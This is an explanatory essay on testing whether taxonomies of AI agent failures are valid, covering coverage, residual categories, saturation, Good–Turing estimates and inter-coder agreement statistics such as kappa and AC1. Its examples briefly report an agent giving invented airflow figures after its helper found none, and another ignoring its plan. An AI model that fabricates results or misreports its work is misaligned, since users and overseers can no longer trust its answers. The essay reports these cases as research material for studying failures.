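# How to tell whether a taxonomy of AI failure modes is valid and not merely exhaustive

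## What is a taxonomy of AI failures, and what would make one valid?

A taxonomy of AI failures sorts the ways AI systems go wrong into defined categories, often arranged in levels. Most recent taxonomies cover agents, which are systems in which a language model works through a task step by step and calls tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. The categories name failure modes, and *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru et al., 2026) defines a failure mode as "a recurring way an agent execution deviates from its intended outcome". Examples include repeating a finished step and skipping a check. MAST, a typical taxonomy, lists fourteen failure modes for systems of several cooperating agents.

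A single failed run can be hard to classify. In one described by Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, an agent had to find the airflow, in cubic feet per minute, of two items from a YouTube video. It handed the search to a second agent, which tried to scroll down a page, passed malformed arguments to the scroll tool, got an error message, and kept trying. The second agent reported that it had not found the figures, but the first agent still answered "1325, 1250". Those numbers appear nowhere in the material it had retrieved.

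Human annotators marked four problems in this run: poor retrieval, abuse of resources (the repeated calls), a formatting error (the malformed arguments) and hallucination (the invented figures). Someone who had to pick one could defend at least three of them, because the malformed call came early, the agent didn't change its approach after repeated errors, and the invented figures reached the user.

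A trace is the full record of what the agents wrote and did. This one is among the 148 traces, with 841 marked errors, that Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues published in *TRAIL* (2025). A collection of failures like that is called a corpus. Coders are the people who assign failures to categories, following a codebook of written definitions, examples and rules. A language model that does the same work is called a judge model.

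The labels in the airflow run at least refer to different things. In another TRAIL trace, however, the model skipped the search agent it had planned to use and answered from its own knowledge, and the annotators labelled that one act both "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance". The codebook defines the first as deviating from the task and the second as not performing the task and doing something else instead. Madvil and colleagues concluded that the two definitions describe the same failure.

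### Where the categories come from

Many taxonomies are built from a corpus of failures. In *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), three coders read failed runs step by step, briefly described each failure, and merged related descriptions into broader categories until new runs added nothing new. They ended with nine categories. *How Does AI Fail Us?* (Zhan, Sun and Miranda, 2023) derived six failure modes from 466 reported incidents, with a computer doing much of the grouping. Language models can now supply the descriptions as well. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a model explained why each marked error was an error, and the researchers condensed the explanations into 4,631 short reasons before grouping them.

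Other taxonomies start from theory. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) begins with four cognitive functions an agent must perform and assigns a category of error to each. Taxonomies commonly combine theory with observed failures. Microsoft's security testers built their first agent taxonomy largely from interviews and thinking through possible attacks, and Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) revises it after a year of testing. Cemri and colleagues set three broad divisions in advance, based on where a repair would be made (the software around the agents, an agent's role, or its knowledge of the subject), and draw every specific category from traces.

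Researchers disagree about what the categories in a taxonomy of AI failures represent. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) distinguishes the errors people observe, the labels they give them, and the hidden failure modes that the labels approximate. On that view, a taxonomy can be wrong by misrepresenting those failure modes. Cemri and colleagues avoid the word "infer" for their method because it would suggest that there is a true taxonomy to recover, and they think there is none. If they are right, a taxonomy can only be more or less useful, so its makers should provide evidence that it is useful.

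A codebook also has to specify whether coders label symptoms or causes. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) notes that one bad step can cause many visible problems, and it sorts failures by where they appear in the trace. The coders for *CodeTracer* (2026) instead start at the failing test output and trace the error back through the decisions that produced it, until they find no earlier mistake. Barke and colleagues label the first failure from which the agent does not recover. In the airflow run, that rule might well skip the malformed call, because the search agent had admitted that it lacked the figures, so the run was arguably still salvageable until the first agent made some up.

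Labeling failures by cause takes more evidence than labeling them by symptom, and that evidence is often unavailable. In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor worked from public reports, which seldom include the technical cause. Their annotators therefore marked each label "known" or "potential", and after they had covered about 12% of the incident database, there were roughly as many known labels as potential ones. Causes can be hard to assign even with a complete trace. Within the same trace, TRAIL's annotators sometimes attributed a malformed scroll call to the tool that received it and sometimes to the model that wrote it.

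The number of labels per run also matters. Barke and colleagues give each failed run exactly one label, although the 44 runs they took from one multi-agent system, Magentic-One, contained 295 failures in total. Only one of their 170 runs was labelled "invalid invocation", the category for malformed tool calls. This suggests that malformed calls seldom caused a run to fail, but they may still have been common.

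Multi-label coding records failures that a single label would omit, but it changes what a percentage means. In *UniACE* (2026), a judge model may give a failed run several labels, and each category's published share is its label count divided by the total number of labels. If ten runs fail, all ten get label A, and five also get label B, then A's share is 10 of 15 labels, or 67%, even though A occurred in every failed run. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), coders assign every label that applies and then choose a primary one.

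### What people do with a taxonomy

Taxonomies are most often used to report failure rates. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST to the traces of its own agents and reports rates of 11.8% for ignoring explicit task instructions and 9.1% for wrongly approving bad output. Anyone who relies on such rates assumes that a second set of coders would have produced similar ones, and that the traces resemble the runs they care about.

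The same work compares three models by failure mode. A valid comparison also requires the coders' mistakes to fall evenly across the models. If a judge model misses errors in confident prose, the model that writes the most confident prose will look better than it is. The difference between two models' failure rates could therefore be an artefact even if each rate is roughly right.

Using a taxonomy to choose a fix requires still more, because it assumes that each category picks out a cause and that failures with the same cause respond to the same remedy. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined 150 software issues that at least one of three coding tools had failed to resolve, and sorted the failures into 25 subcategories. The agent-based tools mostly failed through flawed reasoning and unproductive loops, so the researchers added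 a second agent to supervise the first. The pair resolved 24 of 108 issues on which the original agent had failed, and the gains were largest for failures in the looping, trial-and-error stage that the diagnosis had identified. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for the 25 subcategories, since a second agent reviewing the work might have helped under almost any diagnosis.

Last, a taxonomy can serve as a checklist. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) presents its list as a way to help the industry think through what can go wrong, and Cemri and colleagues have an agent check its own recent trace against a list of failures before it submits an answer. Two overlapping items take the reader a little extra time, but it hardly matters which of them a failure belongs under as long as one prompts a look. Omissions matter more, so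 a checklist mainly needs coverage, the share of failures in a corpus that fit some category. An engineer choosing a fix needs much more than coverage.

### Reliability and validity

Psychologists have argued about the reliability and validity of tests for a century, and their vocabulary transfers well to taxonomies. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent coding gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which the categories capture what their makers say they capture and support the uses people make of them. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) quotes the US professional standards for testing, which define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. A taxonomy that is valid as a checklist could therefore still be invalid as a guide to repairs.

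An older approach divides validity into types. A committee of the American Psychological Association drew up the division in the early 1950s, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explained it and developed its newest type, construct validity. To establish content validity, the investigator defines a universe of items and shows that the test samples it systematically. Predictive validity is the correlation between a test score and some outcome measured later. Construct validity is needed when no outcome or universe of items fully defines what the test measures. The test then measures a construct, such as anxiety, which is an attribute that researchers postulate and can observe only through its effects.

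Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. We can use the scores to predict sweating without interpreting what the test measures. But if someone claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, there are rival explanations to test, such as that it measures academic ambition. Scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, so ambition is an unlikely explanation.

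TRAIL contains both kinds of category. "Rate limiting" means that a server returned error 429, which anyone can check in the log. But no log entry can establish whether an agent deviated from its goal, so that category needs several kinds of evidence, as anxiety does.

Forty years later, Messick combined the types of validity into one in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*. He argued that validity belongs to the interpretation of scores and the actions people take on them, not to the test itself. He used "score" for any coding of observed regularities in behaviour, so his theory can cover failure labels. He also asked for discriminant evidence, which shows that measures of different constructs give distinguishable results. "Goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance" would have discriminant validity if they were applied to different failures, or if the failures given each label behaved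 differently afterwards.

Messick named two general threats to validity. A measure can be too narrow and miss part of the construct, as when a hallucination category includes false statements about the world but not invented tool outputs. It can also reflect something irrelevant to the construct, such as the length of the trace or a coder's preference for one label.

In 2025 several groups applied this body of theory to AI evaluation. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) distinguish four levels: a loose background concept, an explicit definition that ties it to observable things, the instruments that measure it, and the resulting measurements. They argue that machine-learning researchers often jump from the loose concept straight to the instrument, which makes it unclear what they have measured. Their instruments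 include annotation guidelines, so a codebook is one too. They add that validity shown in one setting needs checking again in the next. One reason to check is that, in the AgentRx data, underspecified user requests accounted for a third of the failed runs in simulated retail service and for none in Magentic-One's web and file tasks.

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 reviewers code 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Of these articles, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. About half the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review's own coding also had a measurement problem, because reviewers often disagreed. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their average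 kappa was 0.524, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) expresses construct validity as a statistical requirement that benchmarks for one ability correlate with one another and still be distinguishable from benchmarks for other abilities.

### Four tests

For a taxonomy of failures, these ideas give four tests. Coverage measures the share of failures in a corpus that fit some category. It is weaker than content validity, which also requires the corpus to represent the failures one cares about. Agreement checks whether independent coders give the same failure the same label. Distinctness is a plainer name for discriminant validity. Prediction checks whether knowing a failure's category improves a forecast of what happens next, such as how the run ends, whether the failure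 recurs, or whether a particular fix works.

A taxonomy can pass any of these tests and fail another. The single category "the agent failed" covers every failure, and coders will always agree on it, but an engineer learns nothing from it. Sorting failed runs by day of the week gives full coverage, near-perfect agreement and categories that never overlap, but the day a failure happened probably doesn't affect how to fix it.

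Agreement is the result people most easily mistake for validity. Barke and colleagues report a mean kappa of 0.89 on 30 runs. They reasonably conclude that their taxonomy is well defined and that coders use it consistently, but they don't claim that its nine categories are the right ones. Cemri and colleagues accept a taxonomy only when four judge models apply it with a kappa of at least 0.75, and they say explicitly that this shows consistent application, not correctness. Psychiatric diagnosis, the closest precedent, faced the same gap between agreement and validity decades earlier.

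Agreement between separate research teams would be stronger evidence, according to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026). It collected over sixty named failure categories from 27 papers and found that several independently made taxonomies overlapped. The argument is sound to the extent that the teams are independent, but in this field they are not always. *Repair or Resample?* took its four categories from MAST, and *Diagnosing with Insights* drew on existing taxonomies as well as its own traces.

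Agreement between coders also doesn't show that categories are distinct. Coders who follow a rule to apply "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance" together will agree perfectly on two labels that mean the same thing. And a category can predict well even if the taxonomy covers few failures. If "repeats an identical tool call after an error" reliably identified runs that a simple retry limit would fix, the category would be useful even if nine in ten failures fitted no category.

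## What does covering every failure in a corpus show?

Covering every failure in a corpus shows very little, because a taxonomy can do that and still be uninformative. A single category called "failure" would cover everything. So would a separate category for each failure, which for the TRAIL corpus would mean 841 categories for its 841 marked errors. More often, people add a residual category such as "other" for whatever fits nowhere else, which guarantees 100% coverage however poor the other categories are.

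Coverage can't be used to rank taxonomies, because a good one and a useless one can both score 100%. Low coverage is more informative. If a third of the failures in a corpus fit no named category, the taxonomy is missing something. It's worth reporting both the share of failures that fit a named category and the number of cases that coders excluded before counting.

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) report both in *The AI Risk Repository*. Their repository, based at MIT, is a public database of 1,725 risks they extracted from 74 published documents. One of its two taxonomies classifies each risk by cause, using three questions: whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the outcome is intended, and whether it arises before or after deployment. They could code 86% of the risks, and most of the rest gave too little information or didn't meet their definition of a risk. Each question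 also has an "other" option for ambiguous, unspecified or mixed cases. They put 21% of the coded risks under "other" on the first question, 25% on timing and, by subtraction, about 30% on intent.

### Coverage by residual category

Psychiatry shows how much a residual category can hide. DSM-IV, the fourth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, defined mental disorders by lists of criteria. It gave each broad class of disorders a "not otherwise specified" diagnosis for patients who were clearly ill but didn't meet the criteria for any named disorder. It named two eating disorders, anorexia nervosa and bulimia nervosa. Fairburn and Bohn (2005) explain in *Eating disorder NOS (EDNOS)* that clinicians reached the residual diagnosis by first deciding that a patient had an eating disorder of clinical severity and then ruling out the two named ones, so no particular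 symptom had to be present.

"Eating disorder not otherwise specified" was the most common diagnosis in all four samples of adult outpatients that Fairburn and Bohn compiled, with shares from 50.3% to 70.5% and a weighted average of 60.0%. DSM-IV covered all of these patients, but for most of them the diagnosis only ruled out the named eating disorders. Their illness was about as severe as that of patients with a named disorder. Yet researchers had published no studies of how to treat them, except for a small subgroup with binge eating disorder, and in some countries the diagnosis limited the care that patients could receive or have reimbursed. Fairburn and Bohn suspect that the diagnosis's residual status contributed to this neglect. Agent failures filed under "other" could easily be neglected too, since the label doesn't identify a specific problem to fix.

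Some of the patients just missed a threshold, for instance by bingeing slightly too rarely for a diagnosis of bulimia. Fairburn and Bohn thought a larger group combined features of anorexia and bulimia in a way that neither definition allowed. They considered three remedies: widening the two definitions, adding a category for mixed cases, or merging everything into a single diagnosis of "eating disorder". All three shrink the residual category, and merging eliminates it, so a smaller residual can't show which remedy is right. Fairburn and Bohn preferred merging in the long run because the patients share most of their symptoms and often move from one diagnosis to another.

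The next edition, DSM-5, widened the definition of anorexia, partly by no longer requiring that a patient's periods had stopped. Caudle, Pang and colleagues (2015), in *A retrospective study of the impact of DSM-5 on the diagnosis*, applied both editions to the records of the same 285 patients at a Melbourne clinic. The share of patients in the residual category fell from 34.7% to 11.2%, while the number of anorexia diagnoses rose from 130 to 195. Of the 65 patients who moved into anorexia, 49 had not met the old menstrual criterion. Both changes came only from redrawing the boundary. To judge whether the new boundary is better, we'd need to know whether those 65 patients resemble others with anorexia in how their illness develops and what treatment helps.

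### When to stop adding categories

Researchers can also avoid a residual category by repeatedly revising the named ones. Slattery and colleagues started with existing taxonomies, coded risks with them, changed the categories to accommodate risks that didn't fit, and repeated this until every relevant risk fit. This is a sensible way to build a taxonomy, but because they stopped only when every risk fit, full coverage is not evidence that the categories are good.

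Many makers of failure taxonomies use a related rule and stop reading when new cases add nothing, as Barke and colleagues did with failed runs. The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced the rule in 1967 as "theoretical saturation". In their version, quoted in *Saturation in qualitative research* (Saunders, Sim and colleagues, 2017), a category is saturated when further data no longer help the researcher develop its properties. For a category such as "repeats a finished step", the researcher would keep reading until new cases added nothing about when agents do this, whether they notice, and how the run ends. Glaser and Strauss also expected researchers to seek out groups that differed as much as possible, so that a narrow sample wouldn't pass for a complete one.

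Later authors loosened the rule. According to Saunders and colleagues, many stop when no new codes appear, and some stop when interviews start to sound alike, before any formal analysis. But a list of codes can stop growing well before researchers understand the codes. Braun and Clarke's *To saturate or not to saturate?* describes a study of 25 interviews by Hennink and colleagues. The codebook stabilised after nine interviews, but the researchers needed 16 to 24 to fully understand the rarer and more abstract codes, and they never fully understood some of them.

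The best-known numbers come from a 2006 study by Guest, Bunce and Johnson, who coded 60 interviews with female sex workers in West Africa and found 70% of their 114 themes in the first six interviews and 92% in the first twelve. Other researchers now cite twelve interviews as a sufficient sample, although the women in this study were fairly similar and all answered similar questions. When Hagaman and Wutich studied four sites in different cultures, 16 interviews or fewer were enough at any one site, but themes that cut across the sites took 20 to 40. Similarly, a sample of traces that seems large enough for one agent system may be too small for several.

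Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, also point out a flaw in the 2006 measure. It divides the themes found so far by the themes in the whole dataset, so it always reaches 100% by the last interview. They propose counting the themes in a small base of four to six interviews, then counting the new themes in the next two or three, and dividing the second number by the first. If five traces yield 40 themes and the next two traces add two more, the ratio is 5%, and a researcher who has chosen 5% as the threshold may stop. They call the choice of threshold subjective and don't promise that meeting it means the data are saturated.

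Checking so few additional runs reveals almost nothing about rare failures. A failure that occurs in one run in a hundred has about a 2% chance of appearing in the next two, and even a random sample of 150 runs would miss it 22% of the time.

Braun and Clarke argue, more fundamentally, that saturation treats themes as already present in the data. In the form of thematic analysis they developed, themes are the analyst's interpretations, so another reading can always produce more, and the decision to stop is a judgement. They also find the usual criteria arbitrary, such as whether a theme needs one instance or three, and suspect that researchers often use saturation as a rhetorical device to defend their sample size. But they accept that saturation makes sense when coders look for fixed categories and measure their agreement, which is how people generally use failure taxonomies.

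Even there, saturation is poor evidence that the categories are good, because how soon it arrives depends on how broad they are. In a study by Ando and colleagues that Braun and Clarke discuss, the first 12 of 39 interviews contained all of the themes but only most of the narrower codes. If two teams read the same traces, the one that merged categories more freely would reach saturation first. Saunders and colleagues point out that saturation follows automatically from coding decisions, so it can't independently measure their quality.

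Information systems researchers have more explicit rules for when to stop building a taxonomy. *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) separates objective from subjective "ending conditions". The objective ones are mostly procedural checks. For example, the researchers must have examined all the objects or a representative sample, the last round must have added no categories, and every category must contain at least one object. The subjective ones require the taxonomy to be concise, robust, comprehensive, extendible and explanatory.

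These conditions rule out a list with one category per failure, which isn't concise, and a single category for all failures, which isn't robust because it doesn't separate them. However, the people who built the taxonomy usually judge for themselves whether it is concise and robust, and Nickerson and colleagues left open whether the ending conditions can also be used to evaluate a finished taxonomy. Eight years later, *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021) found that researchers were applying the method inconsistently and without transparency.

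### Failures that haven't happened yet

Saunders and colleagues describe saturation as a prediction about uncollected data, based on data already collected. For a failure taxonomy, the prediction matters most because users will be sorting future failures, not the ones in the corpus. If the corpus is a random sample, the Good–Turing estimate is a simple way to predict how many future failures will fall outside the known categories. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

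Suppose a team draws 150 failures independently, sorts them into categories, and finds that six are each the only member of their category. If the team removed one failure from the sample, the other 149 would still provide a category for it unless it was one of those six. Across all 150 failures, the removed one would therefore belong to an unseen category 6 times out of 150, or 4% of the time. The next failure comes from the same source, so its chance of belonging to an unseen category should be about the same. The estimate is the number of failures that are alone in their category divided by the number of failures in the sample.

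This team's taxonomy covers 100% of its corpus and an estimated 96% of future failures. The estimate that it will miss 4% is rough because it rests on only six failures, and the true figure could plausibly be half or twice as large. We also can't tell from it how many categories are missing. One missing category might account for 4% of all failures, or forty might account for 0.1% each.

The estimate does detect one easy way to reach full coverage, which is to give every failure its own category. All 150 failures would then be alone in their categories, and the team should expect every future failure to need a new one. But the estimate doesn't detect vague categories. A single category called "failure" would bring it to zero, and the team could lower its own estimate from 4% to zero by moving the six lone failures into "other". Anyone who uses the estimate on a taxonomy with a residual category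 should therefore count each failure in that category that would need a category to itself.

The assumption that failures are independent can easily fail. TRAIL averages more than five errors per trace, and an agent that makes the same malformed call ten times can add ten failures to one category in a single run. It is safer to count the categories that occur in only one trace and divide by the number of traces, which estimates how many unseen categories the next trace will contain.

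Selective sampling also distorts the result. If researchers seek out unusual cases, as Glaser and Strauss advised, they will find more lone failures than a random sample would contain, and the estimate will be too high. If they collect incidents from the news, they will miss kinds of failure that never get reported, and no calculation on the corpus can recover them. Guest and colleagues reject probability-based methods for most interview studies because interviewers seldom sample at random. This objection applies less to agents, since a team with access to an agent's logs can usually draw a random sample from them.

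New models and new tasks are a harder problem, because their failures no longer come from the same source. A team that studied only the Magentic-One runs in AgentRx would have seen no failures from underspecified requests. It might have found no failure type that occurred only once, estimated that its list was complete, and then discovered that the missing category was common in retail service. A more direct check is to collect new failures from people who haven't seen the taxonomy and count how many fit it. In one such test, 93.4% of the errors that people named unprompted fitted a 2026 taxonomy.

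### When a missing item costs more than an overlap

Completeness should come first in a hazard checklist and in a regulator's incident register. Officials can merge overlapping entries later, but they can't recover incidents that nobody recorded because the form had no place for them. Here even an "other" box is valuable if someone reads what people put in it.

The AI Risk Repository makes a good case for this kind of completeness. Its second taxonomy sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains, such as fraud or environmental harm, and Slattery and colleagues recommend the subdomains as a checklist for design reviews. The frameworks they drew the risks from covered 8 of the 24 on average, and the broadest covered 20, so a company that relied on any single framework would have missed at least four. Only 7% of the frameworks included risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3% included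 the welfare of AI systems.

Much of the documented checking concerned the search for sources. Two screeners agreed on 21 of 23 trial articles, and people kept suggesting documents after the original search. Up to March 2025, 22 of the 44 suggestions qualified, but only 9 of 78 did from then until December, which may mean that few frameworks remain to be found. The categories got less scrutiny. One reviewer coded each risk, consulting the team where necessary, and Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether independent users can apply the taxonomies reliably.

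This is a minor defect in a checklist. It matters more if regulators use the causal taxonomy to target interventions, as Slattery and colleagues suggest they could, for instance with training requirements for the 37% of risks attributed to human decisions. That percentage measures how often published documents list such risks, as classified by one reader, not how often the harms occur.

The AI Incident Database starts from reported events instead. There is more than one scheme for classifying them. The CSET scheme mainly records the type and severity of the harm, the groups affected and the sector. Pittaras and McGregor record the system's goal, the method it used and the technical cause of the failure. In one incident, Facebook translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. Pittaras and McGregor record the goal as translation and list limited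 training data among the causes.

Pittaras and McGregor let annotators create new tags as they go, so the scheme can always accommodate the next incident. To control this, annotators must link each label to a passage in the report and explain their choice. They also see how others labelled similar incidents, which probably makes the labels more consistent but could also spread an early mistake. The first annotators were researchers and engineers with doctoral-level expertise. Pittaras and McGregor treat disagreement between annotators as a sign that an incident is opaque and hard to diagnose, but it could just as well mean that the tags are unclear.

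Incident reports can also show what is missing from a scheme based on published documents. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) began with an MIT taxonomy, compiled from 13 frameworks, of 23 kinds of measures against AI risks. They had a language model go through 9,705 entries from three incident repositories and extract what companies, courts and others had reportedly done in response. Based on the results, they added nine kinds of response, including lawsuits, regulators' orders, compensation and denial. These nine received 9,629 of the 23,994 labels, or 40%.

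Some of that 40% comes from two additions, "incident investigation" and "training and supportive measures", which Popchanovska and colleagues describe as subdivisions of existing measures. Together they account for 3,222 of the labels. News reports also cover lawsuits and fines more than quiet engineering fixes. Still, the original list had no separate entry for what courts and regulators do, and anyone using it to record responses to incidents would have needed one.

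Popchanovska and colleagues report more checks than the papers on the other two schemes do. A second model compared 375 extracted statements with the original articles and judged 86.7% of the statements faithful. Two people then labelled 300 records without seeing each other's labels or the first model's. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.76 between the two people, and 0.84 and 0.88 between each of them and the first model. But all three worked from the category names without the definitions, so the agreement shows that they applied the names in much the same way. It doesn't show whether their labels match the definitions.

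Only 67 of the 6,893 classified records were labeled only "other", so the taxonomy appears to cover 99% of them. But some of the remaining records were given labels that didn't fit. In one, an executive answered a protest with "I heard your protest, thank you", and an engineer had to leave the hall for interrupting. The model labeled this record as denial, although Popchanovska and colleagues consider neither event a meaningful response to an AI incident.

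They also tried the taxonomy on 50 articles they had not used to build it, and found its categories sufficient. But they had chosen these articles by keyword and by hand, and several of the incidents were already in the repositories. A random sample of later incidents would have been a stronger test of whether the 32 categories cover responses that nobody has seen yet.

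## How is agreement between coders measured, and what can the number hide?

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of failures that two coders label the same way. This percentage can be high even when one coder pays no attention. In an invented example from *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of University of York teaching notes, one observer answers "yes" in 20 of 100 cases and another answers "no" every time, so they agree on 80% of cases.

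The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to correct for this. It compares two quantities. Observed agreement, Po, is the share of failures on which the coders match. Expected agreement, Pe, is the share on which they would match if each coder kept using the labels at the same rate but handed them out without looking at the failures. If coder A says "yes" to a share a of the failures and coder B to a share b, chance alone would make both say "yes" to a × b of them and both say "no" to (1 − a) × (1 − b). Pe is the sum of the two. The coders' agreement beyond chance is Po − Pe, and the most it could be is 1 − Pe, so Cohen divided one by the other:

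kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

For the observer who always says "no", Pe is 0.80, the same as Po, and kappa is 0.

Suppose two coders decide whether the category "skips a check" applies to each of 100 failures. The table gives two invented results, one for a corpus where the category is common and one for a corpus where it is rare.

| | Common category | Rare category |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say yes | 45 | 5 |
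| Only coder A says yes | 8 | 8 |
| Only coder B says yes | 7 | 7 |
| Both coders say no | 40 | 80 |
| Observed agreement | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Expected agreement | 0.501 | 0.781 |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.31 |

When the category is common, coder A says "yes" to 53 of the 100 failures and coder B to 52. Expected agreement is 0.53 × 0.52 + 0.47 × 0.48 = 0.501, and kappa is 0.349 / 0.499 = 0.70. When the category is rare, they say "yes" to 13 and 12, expected agreement is 0.13 × 0.12 + 0.87 × 0.88 = 0.781, and kappa is 0.069 / 0.219 = 0.31. The coders agree on 85 failures and disagree on 15 in both cases, but 85 matches are much less impressive when the category is rare, because two people who mostly say "no" would match on 78 by chance.

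### The dispute over rare categories

Kappa drops for rare categories even if the coders are just as accurate. The University of York notes show this with a simple model in which each coder is right with probability q, whatever the true answer, and the category truly applies to a share t of the failures. The coders agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². Working out Pe in the same way gives

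kappa = t(1 − t) / [t(1 − t) + q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)²]

The term t(1 − t) is largest when the category applies to half the failures and shrinks towards zero as the category becomes rare. Coders who are right 90% of the time agree on 82% of failures however common the category is, but their kappa is 0.64 if it applies to half the failures and 0.25 if it applies to 5%. A taxonomy with a dozen or more categories will usually have several that rare.

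Statisticians disagree about whether this is a defect. Moons and Vandervieren (2025) describe both positions in *Measuring agreement among several raters*. Kilem Gwet objects that kappa estimates chance agreement from all the coders' labels, as if they had assigned every one at random. Kraemer and colleagues answer that high reliability really is hard to achieve when the cases hardly differ.

Two popular remedies change only the estimate of chance agreement, Pe. The prevalence-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, fixes Pe at 0.5, which gives 0.70 for both invented results. Gwet's coefficient, AC1, sets Pe for a yes/no label at 2m(1 − m), where m is the average share of "yes" answers. This value can't exceed 0.5, and it falls as the category becomes rarer. It is 0.22 for the rare category, which gives an AC1 of 0.81, compared with 0.70 for the common one. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) recommend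 AC1 in *High Agreement and High Prevalence* when one answer accounts for more than about 60% of cases.

The drawback is that coders who guess can score well above zero. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, simulated coders who ignored the items and applied each label at random 20% of the time. A kappa based on the coders' pooled labels was about zero, as it should be, but PABAK averaged 0.36 and AC1 averaged 0.53. By the same calculation, coders who said "yes" at random to 12.5% of failures would get an AC1 of 0.72, so the 0.81 for the rare category isn't far above what guessing would produce.

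In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms discussed on social media, on some subsets one annotator gave the same answer to every item, which made kappa exactly 0 while AC1 and raw agreement stayed high. The study attributes the zeros to skewed answers and treats the other two figures as evidence of strong reliability. That seems too generous to me as a general rule, because an annotator who never gives the other answer hasn't shown that they would recognise a case that called for it.

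The right statistic depends partly on whether the "no" answers matter. Anyone who wants to study or fix a rare failure needs coders to find the same instances of it. In the rare-failure example, at least one coder said "yes" to 20 failures, but both said "yes" to only 5 of them. Kappa's 0.31 reflects this low overlap better. Publishing the four counts is better still, since readers can then calculate whichever statistic they prefer.

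### Several coders and several labels

Cohen's kappa is for two coders who each give every failure one label. Joseph Fleiss extended it to larger groups in 1971. His version calculates the share of coder pairs that agree on each failure. If two of three coders choose "repeats a finished step" and the third chooses "skips a check", one of the three pairs agrees. Po is the average of these shares over all failures. To get Pe, Fleiss pooled everyone's labels, squared each category's share of the total and added up the squares. Fleiss' kappa suits studies in which every failure has the same number of coders.

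Krippendorff's alpha allows for gaps. It starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average disagreement between labels that different coders gave the same failure, and De is the disagreement expected between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. A coder who skipped a failure adds no pairs for it. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) needed this in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* because each of their 1,038 doctors diagnosed at most two of nine written cases. Researchers can also decide how much each kind of disagreement counts, for instance by counting a mix-up between two subcategories of the same division as half an error. If they count every mismatch equally and no labels are missing, alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa. For the rare category above, alpha is 0.32 and kappa is 0.31, so switching to alpha doesn't remove the effect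 of prevalence.

When coders may give a failure several labels, one option is to treat each category as a separate yes/no question and calculate a kappa for each. Researchers then often pool the results into one figure by averaging observed agreement (Po) and expected chance agreement (Pe) over the categories and putting the averages into the kappa formula.

A pooled figure can hide a category that coders can't apply consistently. Moons and Vandervieren reanalysed an exercise, published in 1981, in which 30 child psychiatrists each diagnosed three cases, choosing up to three of 20 broad diagnoses for each. The pooled kappa was 0.375. For the diagnosis then called mental retardation it was 1.00, and for "reactive disorders" it was 0.17, although the psychiatrists used that label in about 20 of their 90 sets of diagnoses.

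Pooling also gives rare categories very little weight, because each category counts in proportion to its own 1 − Pe. Eating disorders had a kappa of −0.26 in the same exercise but less than 1% of the total weight. That −0.26 isn't good evidence against the category, because it comes from one psychiatrist using the label once. A separate kappa for each category is informative only if the sample contains enough failures of that kind.

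Another option is to compare the coders' whole sets of labels. The Jaccard overlap divides the number of labels both coders chose by the number that either chose. Suppose one coder marks the airflow run as poor retrieval and hallucination, and another marks it as hallucination, a formatting error and abuse of resources. They share one label out of four, so the overlap is 0.25. The measure ignores categories that neither coder chose, which is usually sensible, but it is undefined when both coders choose nothing. Moons and Vandervieren encountered this in exam marking, where two teachers agreed perfectly by ticking no feedback item for one student's answer, which made the overlap 0 divided by 0.

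Counting shared omissions as agreement can inflate the score. In an example from Menzner and Leidner, three annotators labeled four sentences from news articles using a list of 31 types of bias. They agreed on 91.4% of the yes/no decisions, mainly because they left most of the list unticked. The pooled kappa was 0.23, PABAK 0.83 and AC1 0.90. The annotators never used 20 of the 31 types. Without those 20, the pooled kappa stayed at 0.23, but PABAK fell to 0.52 and AC1 to 0.65. The maker of a failure taxonomy could therefore raise AC1 by adding categories that never apply.

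The Jaccard overlap doesn't correct for chance agreement, but researchers can correct for it by using 1 minus the overlap as the measure of disagreement in Krippendorff's alpha.

### How high is high enough?

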